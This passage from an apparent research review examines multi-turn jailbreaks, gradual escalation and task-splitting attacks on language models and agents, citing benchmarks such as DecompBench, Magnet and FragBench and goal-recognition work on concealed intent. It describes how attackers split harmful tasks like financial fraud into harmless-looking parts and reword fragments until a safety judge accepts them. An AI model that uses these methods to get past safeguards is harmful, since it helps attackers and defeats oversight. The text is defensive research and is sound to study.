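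Reasoning reduced attack success by about half in conversations but by less than a third on single prompts, where the rate fell from 34 to 24 percent. One would expect this difference if reasoning helps a model use earlier turns.

The result also counts against the view that conversations help attackers only by giving them more tries. Without reasoning, five independent tries at the single-prompt success rate of 34 percent would succeed at least once 88 percent of the time, which matches the rate in conversations. With reasoning, five tries at 24 percent would succeed at least once 75 percent of the time, but the measured rate was only 43 percent. This calculation is rough, because five is just the number of tries that fits the first result, and the single-turn and multi-turn tests used different prompts. But it suggests that reasoning did more than make Grok refuse single requests a little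 more often.

Reasoning may also have made Grok better at detecting where conversations were heading, or more likely to refuse the kinds of message that appear in them. Success rates alone can't distinguish these explanations. If xAI gave the two modes different safety training, the comparison also measures the effect of that training. Conley and Chang describe their study as comparative, not causal.

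Young found an even larger difference between two versions of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. The attacker achieved 97 of 100 goals against the standard version and 42 against Kimi K2 Thinking. Young treats this as a controlled test of reasoning because the two have the same architecture and number of parameters. However, Moonshot AI released them as separate models and gave the thinking version further training, which could account for some of the improvement.

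Young's test is also weaker evidence about gradual escalation than the number of turns suggests. Successful attacks on the standard Kimi K2 took only 1.6 turns on average, so there was usually little build-up to notice. The thinking version may have been better at recognizing a single misleading message. It resisted for longer, averaging 17.2 turns per goal, but that average doesn't show whether the earlier turns helped it do so.

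There are also reasons to be cautious about the scores in this study. DeepSeek V3.1 both wrote the attacks and judged the replies. On a sample of 500 conversations, a separate safety classifier agreed with its verdict 79 percent of the time. The attacker also sent more messages to some models than to others, about 80 per goal to each gpt-oss model but only 28 to Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi K2 Thinking had the lowest attack success rate of the ten models, but its lead over gpt-oss may be partly due to receiving fewer messages. The comparison with the standard Kimi K2 doesn't have that problem, because the thinking version received more messages and attacks on it still succeeded less often.

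Reasoning alone did not reliably protect models in either study. Even with reasoning on, more attacks succeeded against Grok than against GPT-5.4 or any Claude model. Gemini 3 Pro also reasons before it answers, and attackers succeeded against it 73 percent of the time. Young lists Cogito 2.1 as a reasoning model, but the attacker achieved 96 of 100 goals against it.

Evidence is also mixed on whether longer reasoning helps models resist attacks. *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem*, the sceptics' main paper, found that higher reasoning effort often made attacks more successful. OpenAI's tests of o1 mostly found the opposite, though they did not measure gradual escalation.

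Young reviews other studies that disagree in the same way. In one, reasoning models became consistently safer when researchers turned thinking off. In another, attacks succeeded slightly less often against DeepSeek-R1 than against a version without reasoning (35 versus 39 percent). Young suggests that the studies disagree because they used different types of attack. Those that found reasoning made models less safe often used attacks aimed at the reasoning itself. This explanation fits the sceptics' paper less well, since that paper used more general automated attacks.

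Another difference could explain that paper's result. The tests of Grok and Kimi compared reasoning with no reasoning, while the sceptics' paper compared more reasoning with less. A model might gain a lot from briefly considering the user's purpose and little from reasoning for longer.

The paper's grader may also matter, because it gave higher scores to more specific and useful answers. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 harmful requests however long it thinks. If longer thinking raises the average usefulness of those 40 answers from 0.5 to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the total score rises from 20 to 28. The attack would look more successful and the answers would be more dangerous, but the model would be no worse at noticing harmful intent.

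To isolate the effect of reasoning, a tester would need to vary the thinking time of a single model without changing its parameters, and count refusals separately from the usefulness of the answers. If the model refuses more often when it has more time to think, it may be making better use of the earlier turns, or it may just be more cautious about questions in general. The tester can distinguish between these by also asking the same final question without the earlier turns.

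A tester can do the same with a model by removing the earlier turns, as Wei and colleagues did in their replays. The figures below are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Share of harmful requests refused | Last message only | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20% | 25% |
| Reasoning on | 50% | 80% |

In this example, the earlier turns add 5 points to the refusal rate without reasoning and 30 points with it. The amount that reasoning adds to the model's use of the conversation is the difference between the two:

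(80 − 50) − (25 − 20) = 25 points

If the bottom right figure were 55 percent instead, the result would be zero, because reasoning would have raised the refusal rate by 30 points in both columns without improving the model's use of the earlier turns. Running the same four tests on harmless conversations would show whether the model had become better at detecting harmful intent or just more likely to refuse.

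### Safety training

The Claude results suggest that a company's training methods matter more than the size of its models. Conley and Chang tested five Claude models, covering three sizes and two generations, and the success rates of multi-turn attacks on them were within about 5 percentage points of each other. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, which were also leading commercial models, succeeded several times as often as those on Claude.

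Cisco says the gap between single-turn and multi-turn results tended to be narrower for companies that publicly emphasise safety and wider for those that emphasise capability. This is weak evidence about safety training, because the study covers only five companies and public statements are a poor measure of how much safety work a company does or what that work involves.

One result from Young's study fits the training explanation better. The attacker achieved 1 of 10 violent goals against the model MiniMax M2, but 7 of 10 goals that violated somebody's privacy. A general ability to work out what a user wants should help the model resist both kinds of goal. Training that concentrated on violence would produce the uneven result, although ten goals per subject is a small sample.

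Developers' own tests cover newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, has separate evaluations for multi-turn attacks and for fixed test prompts. Anthropic describes its method in more detail. Its policy experts specify the aims and tactics of a simulated user, Claude Opus 4.6 writes that user's messages, and the tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation.

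Anthropic's models have become much more capable in 2026, but on these tests they have not clearly become better at handling harmful conversations. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was comparable overall to Sonnet 4.6 on its safety tests, and that Claude Opus 5 behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 in multi-turn conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did better than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons, but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion).

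Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives exact figures for conversations that test child safety. The two names refer to the same model with different safeguards, as do Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The last column shows the results with the system prompt from Anthropic's website, claude.ai, added. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message.

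| Model | Harmful single requests handled safely | Conversations handled appropriately | Conversations, with the claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 100% | 89% (±5) | Not offered there |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 88% (±5) | 98% |
| Sonnet 5 | 99.95% | 88% (±3) | 96% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 86% (±4) | 99% |
| Fable 5.1 | 99.90% | 84% (±6) | 100% |

These models respond safely to almost all harmful requests sent on their own, but they respond inappropriately in 11 to 16 percent of conversations. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, since a conversation contains several replies and one bad reply makes the whole conversation count as a failure. Anthropic also says the detail Fable 5.1 gave in some of these conversations is available in published material on protecting children.

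Fable 5.1, the most recent of these five models, has the lowest score in the third column, but the margins of error overlap, so this isn't evidence of a decline. The scores do count against the idea that this skill steadily improves as models get better in general. The same model played the user in every test, and the tested models, which scored between 84 and 89 percent, had room to improve.

The last column is good evidence that the models already had the necessary ability. With the system prompt, which did not change any parameters, the four models for which Anthropic reports results handled 96 to 100 percent of the conversations appropriately. When Miah and colleagues reminded a small model to consider the whole conversation, it became much less willing to answer harmless prompts. Anthropic's system prompt had a much smaller effect on harmless requests, raising Fable 5.1's refusal rate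 across all subjects from 0 to 0.34 percent.

A stronger model may be better at applying such an instruction only where it is needed, which would be a benefit of scale. But the two instructions were different, and Anthropic measured the downside on single requests, which can't show how a model handles a harmless conversation that gradually becomes sensitive.

Anthropic's reviewers also read the transcripts across several subjects and found that Mythos 5.1 usually kept refusing the most harmful steps. In one influence-operations test, it helped with the legitimate messages for a social media campaign but declined to help disguise the accounts as independent people. At other times it helped before establishing what the user intended, or relaxed a limit it had already set.

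A model that helps too early might benefit from getting better at recognising the user's goal, but one that relaxes its own limit has already recognised a problem and needs to get better at acting on that judgment for the rest of the conversation. Reasoning has not removed either weakness in this model, which always reasons before it answers. Anthropic says neither pattern was pervasive and that its system prompt partly mitigates both.

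To isolate the effect of safety training, a developer would have to train copies of one model on different safety data while keeping size and reasoning the same. Miah and colleagues did this with a small model, and training it on conversations reduced attack success by about 60 points. Attack success fell less when Grok 4.1 Fast used reasoning, although the attacks and models were different. Miah and colleagues' training also taught the model how to reason about a conversation, so the result does not completely separate the effect of safety training from that of reasoning.

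Anthropic already has part of what it would need to run such a test on a leading model, because it makes "helpful-only" versions of its models, without the usual safeguards, to measure what they can do. It could train one copy of a helpful-only model on harmful single requests and another on the same number of harmful conversations, then compare both with the original. If the copy trained on conversations refused to help with many more harmful goals in new conversations than the other two did, the training data would explain the difference, because all three models would have the same size and the same ability to reason.

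## How well language models infer a goal from partial evidence

A model that helps with a harmful goal may have failed to infer what the user wanted, or it may have inferred it and helped anyway. Refusal rates can't separate these two failures. In goal recognition, a field of AI research older than today's chat assistants, researchers test inference without involving a decision to refuse. They show a program some of the actions that a person or robot has taken, and the program has to infer the goal.

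### Planning in reverse

A planning program starts from a goal and searches for actions that achieve it. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) describes recognition as planning in reverse, where the program starts from the actions and searches for goals that explain them.

| Part | In a kitchen |
|---|---|
| Domain | The actions a cook can take, what each requires and what it changes |
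| Initial state | The food is in the cupboard and the pan is cold |
| Candidate goals | An omelette or pancakes |
| Observed actions | The cook takes some flour |

Older systems compared the observed actions with a library of known plans, which someone had to write first. Ramírez and Geffner used a model of the domain instead of a plan library. In their method, a goal explains the actions if someone pursuing it efficiently could have taken all of them. The program finds the most efficient plan for reaching the goal, then the most efficient plan that reaches it and includes the observed actions. If the second plan is as efficient as the first, the goal remains a candidate.

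In this kitchen, making an omelette takes four actions and making pancakes takes six. An omelette doesn't need flour, so a cook who took flour while making one would use five actions. That is one more than necessary, so the program rules out the omelette. Pancakes need flour, so they still take six actions.

Real people waste effort, and a rule this strict can eliminate every goal, including the true one. A year later, Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced it with a probability. For each goal *G*, the program calculates Δ, the cost of reaching the goal with the observed actions *O* minus the cost of reaching it without them. The probability of seeing those actions from someone with that goal is then

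P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

The positive number β sets how strongly the program assumes that people avoid wasted effort. For the omelette, Δ is 5 − 4 = 1. If β is also 1, a cook making an omelette takes flour with a probability of 27 percent, while a cook making pancakes is certain to take it. If the two dishes were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives pancakes a probability of 79 percent once the cook takes flour.

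One test simulated a hacker with 15 possible goals. When the program was given only 10 percent of the hacker's actions, it always ranked the true goal first, though an average of 1.8 goals tied for first. That is impressive, but the result comes from only 15 problems, and the simulated hackers took efficient routes to their goals without trying to hide anything.

The method is also slow because the program has to solve two planning problems for every candidate goal. In a test with 20 candidates, the exact version took 20 to 35 minutes per problem.

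### Scoring by landmarks

Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, found a much faster way. A landmark is an action or condition that every route to a goal must include. The program works out each goal's landmarks once, then counts how many it has observed:

score = landmarks observed / all landmarks of the goal

The omelette has four landmarks: taking eggs, cracking them, heating the pan and folding the omelette. The pancakes have six: taking eggs, cracking them, taking flour, adding milk, heating the pan and flipping the pancake. Milk is optional in an omelette, so adding it is not one of the omelette's landmarks.

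Pereira and colleagues also developed a version that gives more weight to landmarks that few candidate goals share. In the last two columns below, a landmark shared by both dishes counts half as much as one that belongs to a single dish.

| Latest action | Omelette | Pancakes | Omelette, weighted | Pancakes, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes eggs | 25% | 17% | 20% | 11% |
| Cracks eggs | 50% | 33% | 40% | 22% |
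| Takes flour | 50% | 50% | 40% | 44% |
| Adds milk | 50% | 67% | 40% | 67% |
| Heats the pan | 75% | 83% | 60% | 78% |
| Flips the pancake | 75% | 100% | 60% | 100% |

The omelette leads at first only because its recipe is shorter. Both dishes begin with eggs, so the first two actions don't help distinguish them. Flour is the first useful clue, and only the weighted score puts pancakes ahead at that point. Flour is like the request that could raise the estimate in the seven-request example, because that request is needed for the harmful goal but not for the legitimate project.

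Someone who sees only that a cook is heating a pan cannot tell which dish the cook is making. Judging each message in a conversation on its own has the same weakness, because the latest message may be the least informative one.

### Language models choosing from a list of goals

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, May 2026) compared four language models with the landmark method. The models received no worked examples or special training ("zero-shot"). Each prompt contained a formal description of the domain, the initial state, the candidate goals and the observed actions. The model had to give every goal a likelihood, name the most likely goal (or goals, if tied), and then explain its answer.

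The problems came from four domains. In Blocks World, an agent stacks lettered blocks, with about 20 candidate goals. Campus involves a student's movements and has only two candidate goals. Driverlog involves drivers, trucks and packages, and has about seven. Dock-Worker Robots also has about seven, and its full plans average 52 actions.

The researchers showed the models about 10, 30, 50, 70 or 100 percent of the actions in each plan, removing the rest at random. They used 429 problems at each of the first four levels and 163 at the 100 percent level. They counted an answer as correct if the true goal was among those the model named.

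| Share of actions observed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 45% | 59% | 69% | 87% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 69% | 77% | 86% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 37% | 45% | 55% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 32% | 36% | 38% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 7% | 21% | 25% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, seems to beat the landmark method easily when evidence is scarce, but it does so partly by naming several goals, which makes it more likely to include the right one. In Blocks World, it named 6.6 goals on average at the 10 percent evidence level and included the right one 63 percent of the time. Picking that many goals at random would include the right one about a third of the time.

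Precision penalizes naming extra goals. A model that names four goals, including the right one, scores a quarter of a point instead of a full point, and a model that misses the right goal scores nothing.

| | Goals named, 10% of actions | Precision, 10% of actions | Goals named, all actions | Precision, all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 1.3 | 39% | 1.2 | 89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.9 | 28% | 1.3 | 94% |
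| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 15% | 1.3 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 16% | 1.8 | 32% |

By this measure, the landmark method is clearly best on sparse evidence, and GPT-OSS-20B is slightly better once every action is visible. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell with more evidence because it named fewer goals. Between the 10 and 30 percent levels, the number it named dropped from 4.6 to 2.0, so it missed more often, but its precision rose from 15 to 22 percent.

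GPT-4o learned something from seeing more of the actions, but far less than the other methods did. Its accuracy was 45 percent with a tenth of the evidence and with all of it, and Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on fixed prior beliefs about which goals were likely. That conclusion is a little too strong, because GPT-4o also narrowed its answer from 4.1 goals to 1.8 on average. If it had narrowed the answer at random, its accuracy would have dropped to about 19 percent.

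GPT-4o's perfect accuracy in Campus also overstates how well it inferred the goal. At the 10 percent level, it named an average of 1.9 of the two possible goals, so it was usually naming both.

The two commercial models did worst on long plans. In Dock-Worker Robots, GPT-5.4 identified the goal 54 percent of the time and GPT-4o 25 percent, even with the whole plan to read. GPT-OSS-20B and the landmark method both reached 93 percent. Some models therefore did not reliably infer the goal even from a full record, which matters for safeguards that read a whole session.

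### The likely role of reasoning

Surprisingly, a model with 20 billion parameters did much better than GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The reasoning settings probably explain much of the gap. Gusmão and colleagues don't specify how much reasoning GPT-5.4 used, but the default setting is "none", according to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.4*.

The length of the answers supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.4 wrote about 1,200 tokens per problem, not many more than GPT-4o's 900, and the required scores and explanation would account for most of those 1,200. GPT-OSS-20B wrote between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens per problem.

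The answer format would have made this difference more important. The researchers put the scores before the explanation so that the explanation could not influence them. A model without a separate reasoning stage therefore had to score the goals before writing any analysis, while GPT-OSS-20B could reason at length before starting its answer.

If GPT-5.4 did run without reasoning, these results support the view that reasoning helps models recognise goals and suggest that it can matter more than model size. But more reasoning was not always enough. Qwen 3.5-9B wrote even more than GPT-OSS-20B, between 14,000 and 19,000 tokens, and often returned an empty or unusable answer. In Campus it was right every time at the 70 percent level and never right with all the actions visible, which reflects its formatting more than its ability to infer goals.

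Running GPT-5.4 on the same problems at several reasoning levels would settle the question. All four models are also weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which would probably score higher on these puzzles.

### Mistakes that could affect safeguards

Gusmão and colleagues read the models' explanations in Blocks World to see what went wrong. Some of GPT-4o's explanations contradicted its own answers. In one case, it gave every goal the same score on the grounds that none mentioned a certain block, although several did. GPT-4o also tended to favour whichever goal came first in the list.

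GPT-5.4 reasoned more carefully but often chose a goal too early. In one problem, with 30 percent of the actions visible, it narrowed the list to a few goals that included the right one, then confidently chose a wrong one.

In another problem, given a finished tower, GPT-5.4 inferred that the agent was still building a taller one. A safeguard that made this mistake might treat a student's completed project as a step towards something harmful. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes made the opposite mistake and took an unfinished tower for the final goal. In a conversation, that would mean assuming that the user wants nothing beyond what they have already asked for.

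The prompt may have caused some of these errors. It did not include a warning that actions might be missing, and a sequence with gaps can look impossible. In one such case, GPT-OSS-20B gave all 21 goals the same score. The models' explanations also don't reliably show what caused the errors, because the models wrote them after giving their scores.

### Intent in conversation

Conversation differs greatly from tasks with blocks because people can say what they want. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests whether models change their interpretation of a user's intent when the user explains it. Its benchmark, CarryOnBench, contains 5,970 simulated conversations with 14 models. Each simulated user has a harmless purpose but opens with a question that sounds malicious, then clarifies the purpose over later turns.

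After the opening question alone, the models provided 10.5 to 37.6 percent of the information the user legitimately needed. When the user included the harmless purpose in that first message, the models provided 25.1 to 72.1 percent. Thirteen of the 14 models eventually gave more information when the user clarified the purpose over a conversation than when the user stated it in a single prompt.

These results show that models use later turns to revise a first impression. Part of the gain may come from the extra replies, since several replies can contain more information than one. The test covers only cases where a model comes to trust users more because of what they say about themselves. A person with a harmful goal could offer the same explanation, so a model's readiness to accept it is not evidence that the model can detect a goal the user never mentions.

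### People who conceal their goals

Most goal recognition research assumes that the person being observed isn't trying to mislead. *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three situations. In keyhole recognition, people don't know they are being watched, or know but don't change their behaviour. In intended recognition, they try to make their goal clear, as the users in CarryOnBench do. In adversarial recognition, they try to hide it, as users do in gradual escalation and decomposition.

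*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) defines goal obfuscation as acting towards a real goal in a way that leaves the observations consistent with several goals. Innocent people create the same ambiguity by accident. In an example from Masters and colleagues, a cook boiling water may be about to make pasta or boil an egg. Ambiguity alone is therefore weak evidence that someone is hiding their goal.

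Concealment has limits if the observer sees everything. Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, studied a traveller who wants to keep a destination secret for as long as possible. They assumed that all the possible destinations start out equally likely and that the observer uses the method of Ramírez and Geffner. Near the real destination, there is a zone in which the observer will always rank it first, whatever route the traveller took. The radius of that zone is at least

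r = (d(g, h) + d(s, g) − d(s, h)) / 2

Here *s* is the start, *g* the real destination, *h* another possible destination, and *d* the shortest distance between two points. If there are several other possible destinations, the limit is the smallest radius that any of them gives.

For example, a hospital robot starts 10 steps from a scanner that it must not touch and 10 steps from a charging point. If the scanner and the charging point are 6 steps apart, the radius is (6 + 10 − 10) / 2 = 3 steps. If they are 2 steps apart, it is 1 step. An observer therefore gets very little warning of a dangerous goal that is close to a harmless one, as the goals of Reworr's criminal hacker and penetration tester are.

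An observer who sees the traveller arrive always learns the destination. A conversation with a language model usually doesn't include that last step, because the user can take the answers away and combine them elsewhere. The conversation may end while several purposes still fit the requests, so there is no guarantee that the user's goal will become clear.

Masters and colleagues also tested how well people recognise concealed goals. They told thirty participants which outcomes were dangerous, then showed them animations of warehouse robots, hospital robots and delivery vehicles. Participants pressed a button when something looked suspicious.

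| Behaviour | Flagged as suspicious | Average steps before the flag | Average distance from danger when flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route to a safe goal | 23% | 14 | 14 steps |
| Direct route to a dangerous goal | 92% | 16 | 15 steps |
| Loitering near a dangerous goal | 87% | 22 | 15 steps |
| Route that kept a safe goal equally likely | 85% | 24 | 11 steps |
| Route with misleading detours | 88% | 30 | 12 steps |

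Concealment delayed suspicion more than it prevented it. Counting steps exaggerates the delay, because detours make a route longer. Distance from the danger is a fairer measure, and agents on the two deceptive routes got about three steps closer before the observers flagged them. The results varied a good deal between trials. The observers caught most of the dangerous agents, but they also flagged 23 percent of the safe runs, which is a high false-positive rate.

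Knowing the landmarks can help someone hide a goal as well as infer one. *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (Price, Pereira and colleagues) uses landmarks to generate plans whose final goal an observer cannot determine.

### From listed goals to real conversations

A model that chooses among 20 block towers is given a list that contains the right answer. In a conversation, the model has no such list, so it has to generate the harmful goal before it can weigh the evidence for it. A developer could provide a list of harmful goals, but the list would also need to include harmless projects that produce similar questions. Otherwise, the model would choose whichever harmful goal fitted best, even if the user's project were harmless.

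The starting probabilities also differ between the puzzles and real use. Ramírez and Geffner's method accepts any starting probabilities, but they tested it with equally likely goals. Harmful goals are rare among real users, as in the seven-request example, so a model that does well on the puzzles could still flag far too many innocent people.

Landmarks are also less useful. Everyone who makes pancakes has to crack eggs, but hardly anyone has to ask how. Users ask only about the steps they find difficult, so a conversation may resemble the 10 percent level of the 2026 study, where every method was least precise. The difficult steps may also be the most distinctive, which would help an observer with enough expertise to recognise them. The study can't show which effect is larger, because its researchers removed actions at random.

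Fu and colleagues found that inferring a goal correctly doesn't guarantee a safe response. GPT-OSS-20B was the best of the four models at inferring goals, yet in Young's tests an automated attacker achieved most of its harmful goals against the same model. The two tests are too different to compare directly, and some of the successful attacks may have hidden their purpose well.

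## What models do when each request arrives alone

If no single conversation contains enough evidence of harmful intent, a model that refuses almost every openly harmful task would probably still carry out most parts of such a task when each part arrives alone. In 2026, researchers tested this prediction on some of the strongest commercial models, and security teams published detailed accounts of attackers who split their work into separate requests.

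### DecompBench

*Hidden in Plain Sight* introduces DecompBench, a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents. The agents work in a simulated office with a database, a code repository, a messaging system and shared file storage. The tasks cover eight kinds of harm, and nearly half involve financial crime or tampering with audit records.

Earlier tests of splitting often used tasks written as single requests, whose parts may still look harmful. The DecompBench team at Carnegie Mellon University designed its tasks to be split. The team listed 335 ordinary actions that the office software allows and wrote 101 outlines of harmful plans, each needing several dependent steps. A language model turned the filled-in outlines into task descriptions and later divided each task into three to nine parts, six on average. Three safety classifiers, given each part alone, labelled 96.5 to 97.3 percent of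 the 1,522 parts harmless.

Each agent attempted every task both as a single request and as a series of parts, with the conversation history cleared between parts. Changes to files and databases remained, as they would if a person used a new account for each part. An attempt was a full success only if it passed every check for that task. Fixed rules decided about three quarters of the checks, and GPT-4o judged at least part of the rest.

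| Agent | Refused the whole task | Refused any part of the split task | Completed the split task | Failed the split task without refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 68.3% | 26.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 68.1% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 64.4% | 26.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 53.0% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 93.7% | 16.6% | 48.2% | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 42.7% | 42.7% |
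| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9% | 1.8% | 32.0% | 66.1% |

Six of the seven agents refused 88.3 to 96.4 percent of the whole tasks but only 5.5 to 16.6 percent of the split ones. They fully completed at most 2.8 percent of the whole tasks and 42.7 to 68.3 percent of the split ones. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, refused far fewer of the whole tasks and completed 15.7 percent of them.

Fewer refusals explain most of the rise, but splitting also made the work easier. The whole-task descriptions gave only the intended result, while the parts told the agent what to do at each step. Qwen3-Coder-30B completed about 21 percent of the whole tasks it did not refuse, compared with 33 percent of the split ones.

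GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 refused more than twice as many split tasks as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, a difference too large to be chance. This is some evidence that stronger models detect more, but they may have refused without inferring the hidden plan. GPT-5.6 refused 42 tasks, and the three safety classifiers each flagged between 41 and 53 individual parts. If GPT-5.6 refused mostly those parts, it was reacting to requests that still looked harmful on their own.

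The stronger agents may also have found evidence outside the conversation. Later parts relied on files left by earlier parts, and an agent that examined those files could have learned something about the plan, which a chat model without access to them could not do.

### Failures of execution

Among the split tasks that were not fully completed, refusals accounted for only 2.8 to 32.1 percent, depending on the agent. In the rest, the agent tried to do the work and failed. For six of the agents, refusals accounted for about nine in ten failures when the task was given whole.

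Nearly every part looks harmless in this test, so an agent has little reason to refuse, and the remaining failures are mistakes in carrying out the work. Agents sent badly formed commands, entered wrong values, could not find the right table or ran out of steps. Misuse of the office software was the most common cause for four of the seven agents, although no single cause accounted for more than 30 percent of any agent's execution failures.

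Many failed attempts made substantial progress. The agents passed between 62 and 87 percent of all checks on split tasks. When GPT-5-mini failed without refusing, its first mistake came in the last third of the sequence 57 percent of the time. Clearing the history caused some of these failures. An agent would misread a value that an earlier part had produced, and every later part would then use the wrong value. A person checking the results between sessions could have corrected the error.

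Refusals will matter more as agents become more reliable, because they will be the main obstacle left to completing a split task. If the agents refused as often as they do now but made no mistakes in execution, they would complete between 83 and 98 percent of the split tasks, depending on the agent. Developers have good reason to fix those mistakes because they also spoil legitimate work.

The benchmark does not yet show that trend. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 are more capable than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but more of their attempts failed for reasons other than refusal. GPT-5.6 completed 20 percentage points fewer split tasks than GPT-5-mini, and extra refusals account for about 11 of those points. Claude Opus 5 completed 25 points fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5, and extra refusals account for about 8. After reading records of the attempts, the researchers attributed the stronger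 models' failures to overthinking.

Some of that overthinking could be caution. The researchers counted a refusal only when an agent explicitly declined, so an agent that became suspicious and stalled would count as failing the task. If that happened, the figures understate how often stronger models resisted. But if the agents were just working inefficiently, later versions will probably complete more of these tasks.

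A model's ability also matters to the attacker. The researchers gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model that had been modified to remove its tendency to refuse, and it did not complete any of them, though it never refused. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* reports that a weaker model can benefit from consulting a stronger one about one part of a task at a time.

### The same parts delivered in three ways

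DecompBench compares a harmful request with a series of harmless-looking ones, so the wording, the amount of guidance and the available history all change together. To measure the effect of missing history alone, a tester has to keep the parts the same and change only how they arrive. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026), which also proposes a detector of the same name, reports such an experiment with nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

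The study used two harmful goals, one involving online fraud and one involving an improvised weapon, which an expert had divided into parts. Each model received each goal 20 times in each of three ways, for a total of 1,080 runs. A language model scored the combined results of each run against a checklist, and a run counted as a success if it met at least half the items. This standard is much lower than DecompBench's, so the success rates are not comparable.

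| How the parts arrived | In the party example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| All in one prompt | Maria hands Tom a list of all her questions | 18.7% |
| One at a time in one conversation | Maria asks Tom the questions one by one | 26% |
| In separate sessions | Maria asks a different friend each question | 37.4% |

By the end of a conversation, the model has seen the same parts as it would in one prompt. A model that combined evidence across turns as well as it did within a message should do nearly as well when the parts arrive one at a time. The rise of 7.3 points is a rough measure of the effect of weak integration across turns. It is probably too high, because in a conversation the model has to answer the early parts before it sees the later ones, and even a model that combined evidence perfectly could not use parts it had not yet seen.

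Moving the parts into separate sessions added another 11.4 points. A later session might include a needed result from an earlier one, but nothing else from that conversation. On these figures, missing history caused about 60 percent of the total increase and weak integration at most 40 percent.

The 18.7 percent success rate with everything in one prompt is larger than either the increase from there to 26 percent in conversations or the further increase to 37.4 percent in separate sessions. With one prompt, the models could read all the parts before responding, so neither missing history nor the boundaries between turns can explain those successes. Better judgment could reduce both the single-prompt and conversation rates. It would reduce the separate-session rate much less, because each session would still contain only one part. Attackers who could choose would then have more reason to use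 separate sessions.

This division of the increase is approximate because the ways of delivering the parts differed in more than what the model could read. In the separate sessions, an automated user kept talking to a new assistant until each part was finished, which may have given the assistant more chances to complete the work. But Isak and Dressman found that refusals made up a smaller share of failures as the parts were spread more widely, which suggests that weaker safety judgment caused at least part of the increase.

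The reported 95 percent confidence intervals do not overlap, but by a simple calculation, 360 runs for each delivery give each rate a margin of error of 4 or 5 points, so the 7.3-point rise is less certain than the 11.4-point one. The runs also cover only two goals, so they provide little evidence about others, and results differed widely even between these two. Gemini 3.1 Pro met four of the six checklist items for the weapon goal in 73 to 95 percent of runs, but met each of the eight items for the fraud goal in at most 24 percent.

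Some models differed from the average. Splitting did not meaningfully change the success rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 scored zero on 12 of the 14 checklist items across all three deliveries. The judge occasionally gave it credit on the other two, but only for avoiding a flaw in material it never produced.

GPT-5.6's result seems to conflict with DecompBench, where the same model completed nearly half of the split tasks. One possible explanation is that DecompBench's parts looked more innocent. DecompBench used classifiers to confirm that its parts looked harmless, but when an expert divides a weapon into three parts, a knowledgeable model may still recognise each one.

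But GPT-5.6 may also have refused requests on these subjects too readily, and the experiment included no harmless requests on the same subjects to test this. The researchers accessed all nine models through GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant whose own filters or instructions may have affected the results. A score of zero is a good result for these two goals, but it does not show that GPT-5.6 can recognise a harmful plan from one ordinary part.

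### Fragments based on real campaigns

*FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on published reports of 24 real cyberattack campaigns. There is direct evidence that the attackers used a language model in 13 of them. In five others, investigators inferred that a model was used or found signs of one only in malware that nobody had seen in use. In the remaining six, the use of a model is unconfirmed.

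The researchers could not copy the attackers' conversations, so they wrote requests that would reproduce parts of each campaign. Claude Opus divided these into 4 to 16 fragments. With 100 variations of each campaign, the benchmark contains 25,400 fragments, each meant for a separate session.

An automated system then reworded the fragments that a safety judge had refused. The judge read one fragment at a time, and its acceptance rate rose from about 60 percent to nearly 100 percent within ten rounds. It fails on the finished benchmark because the researchers had the fragments reworded until it accepted them. The benchmark shows that an attacker can remove the warning signs from single requests, but it does not measure how often real attackers succeed.

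The acceptance rate before rewording is more informative because it shows that splitting a task does not automatically make its parts look innocent. About 40 percent of the fragments looked suspicious or unclear to the judge, even though the researchers had already tried to make them look legitimate. If each of ten fragments had an independent 60 percent chance of acceptance, all ten would be accepted only 0.6 percent of the time.

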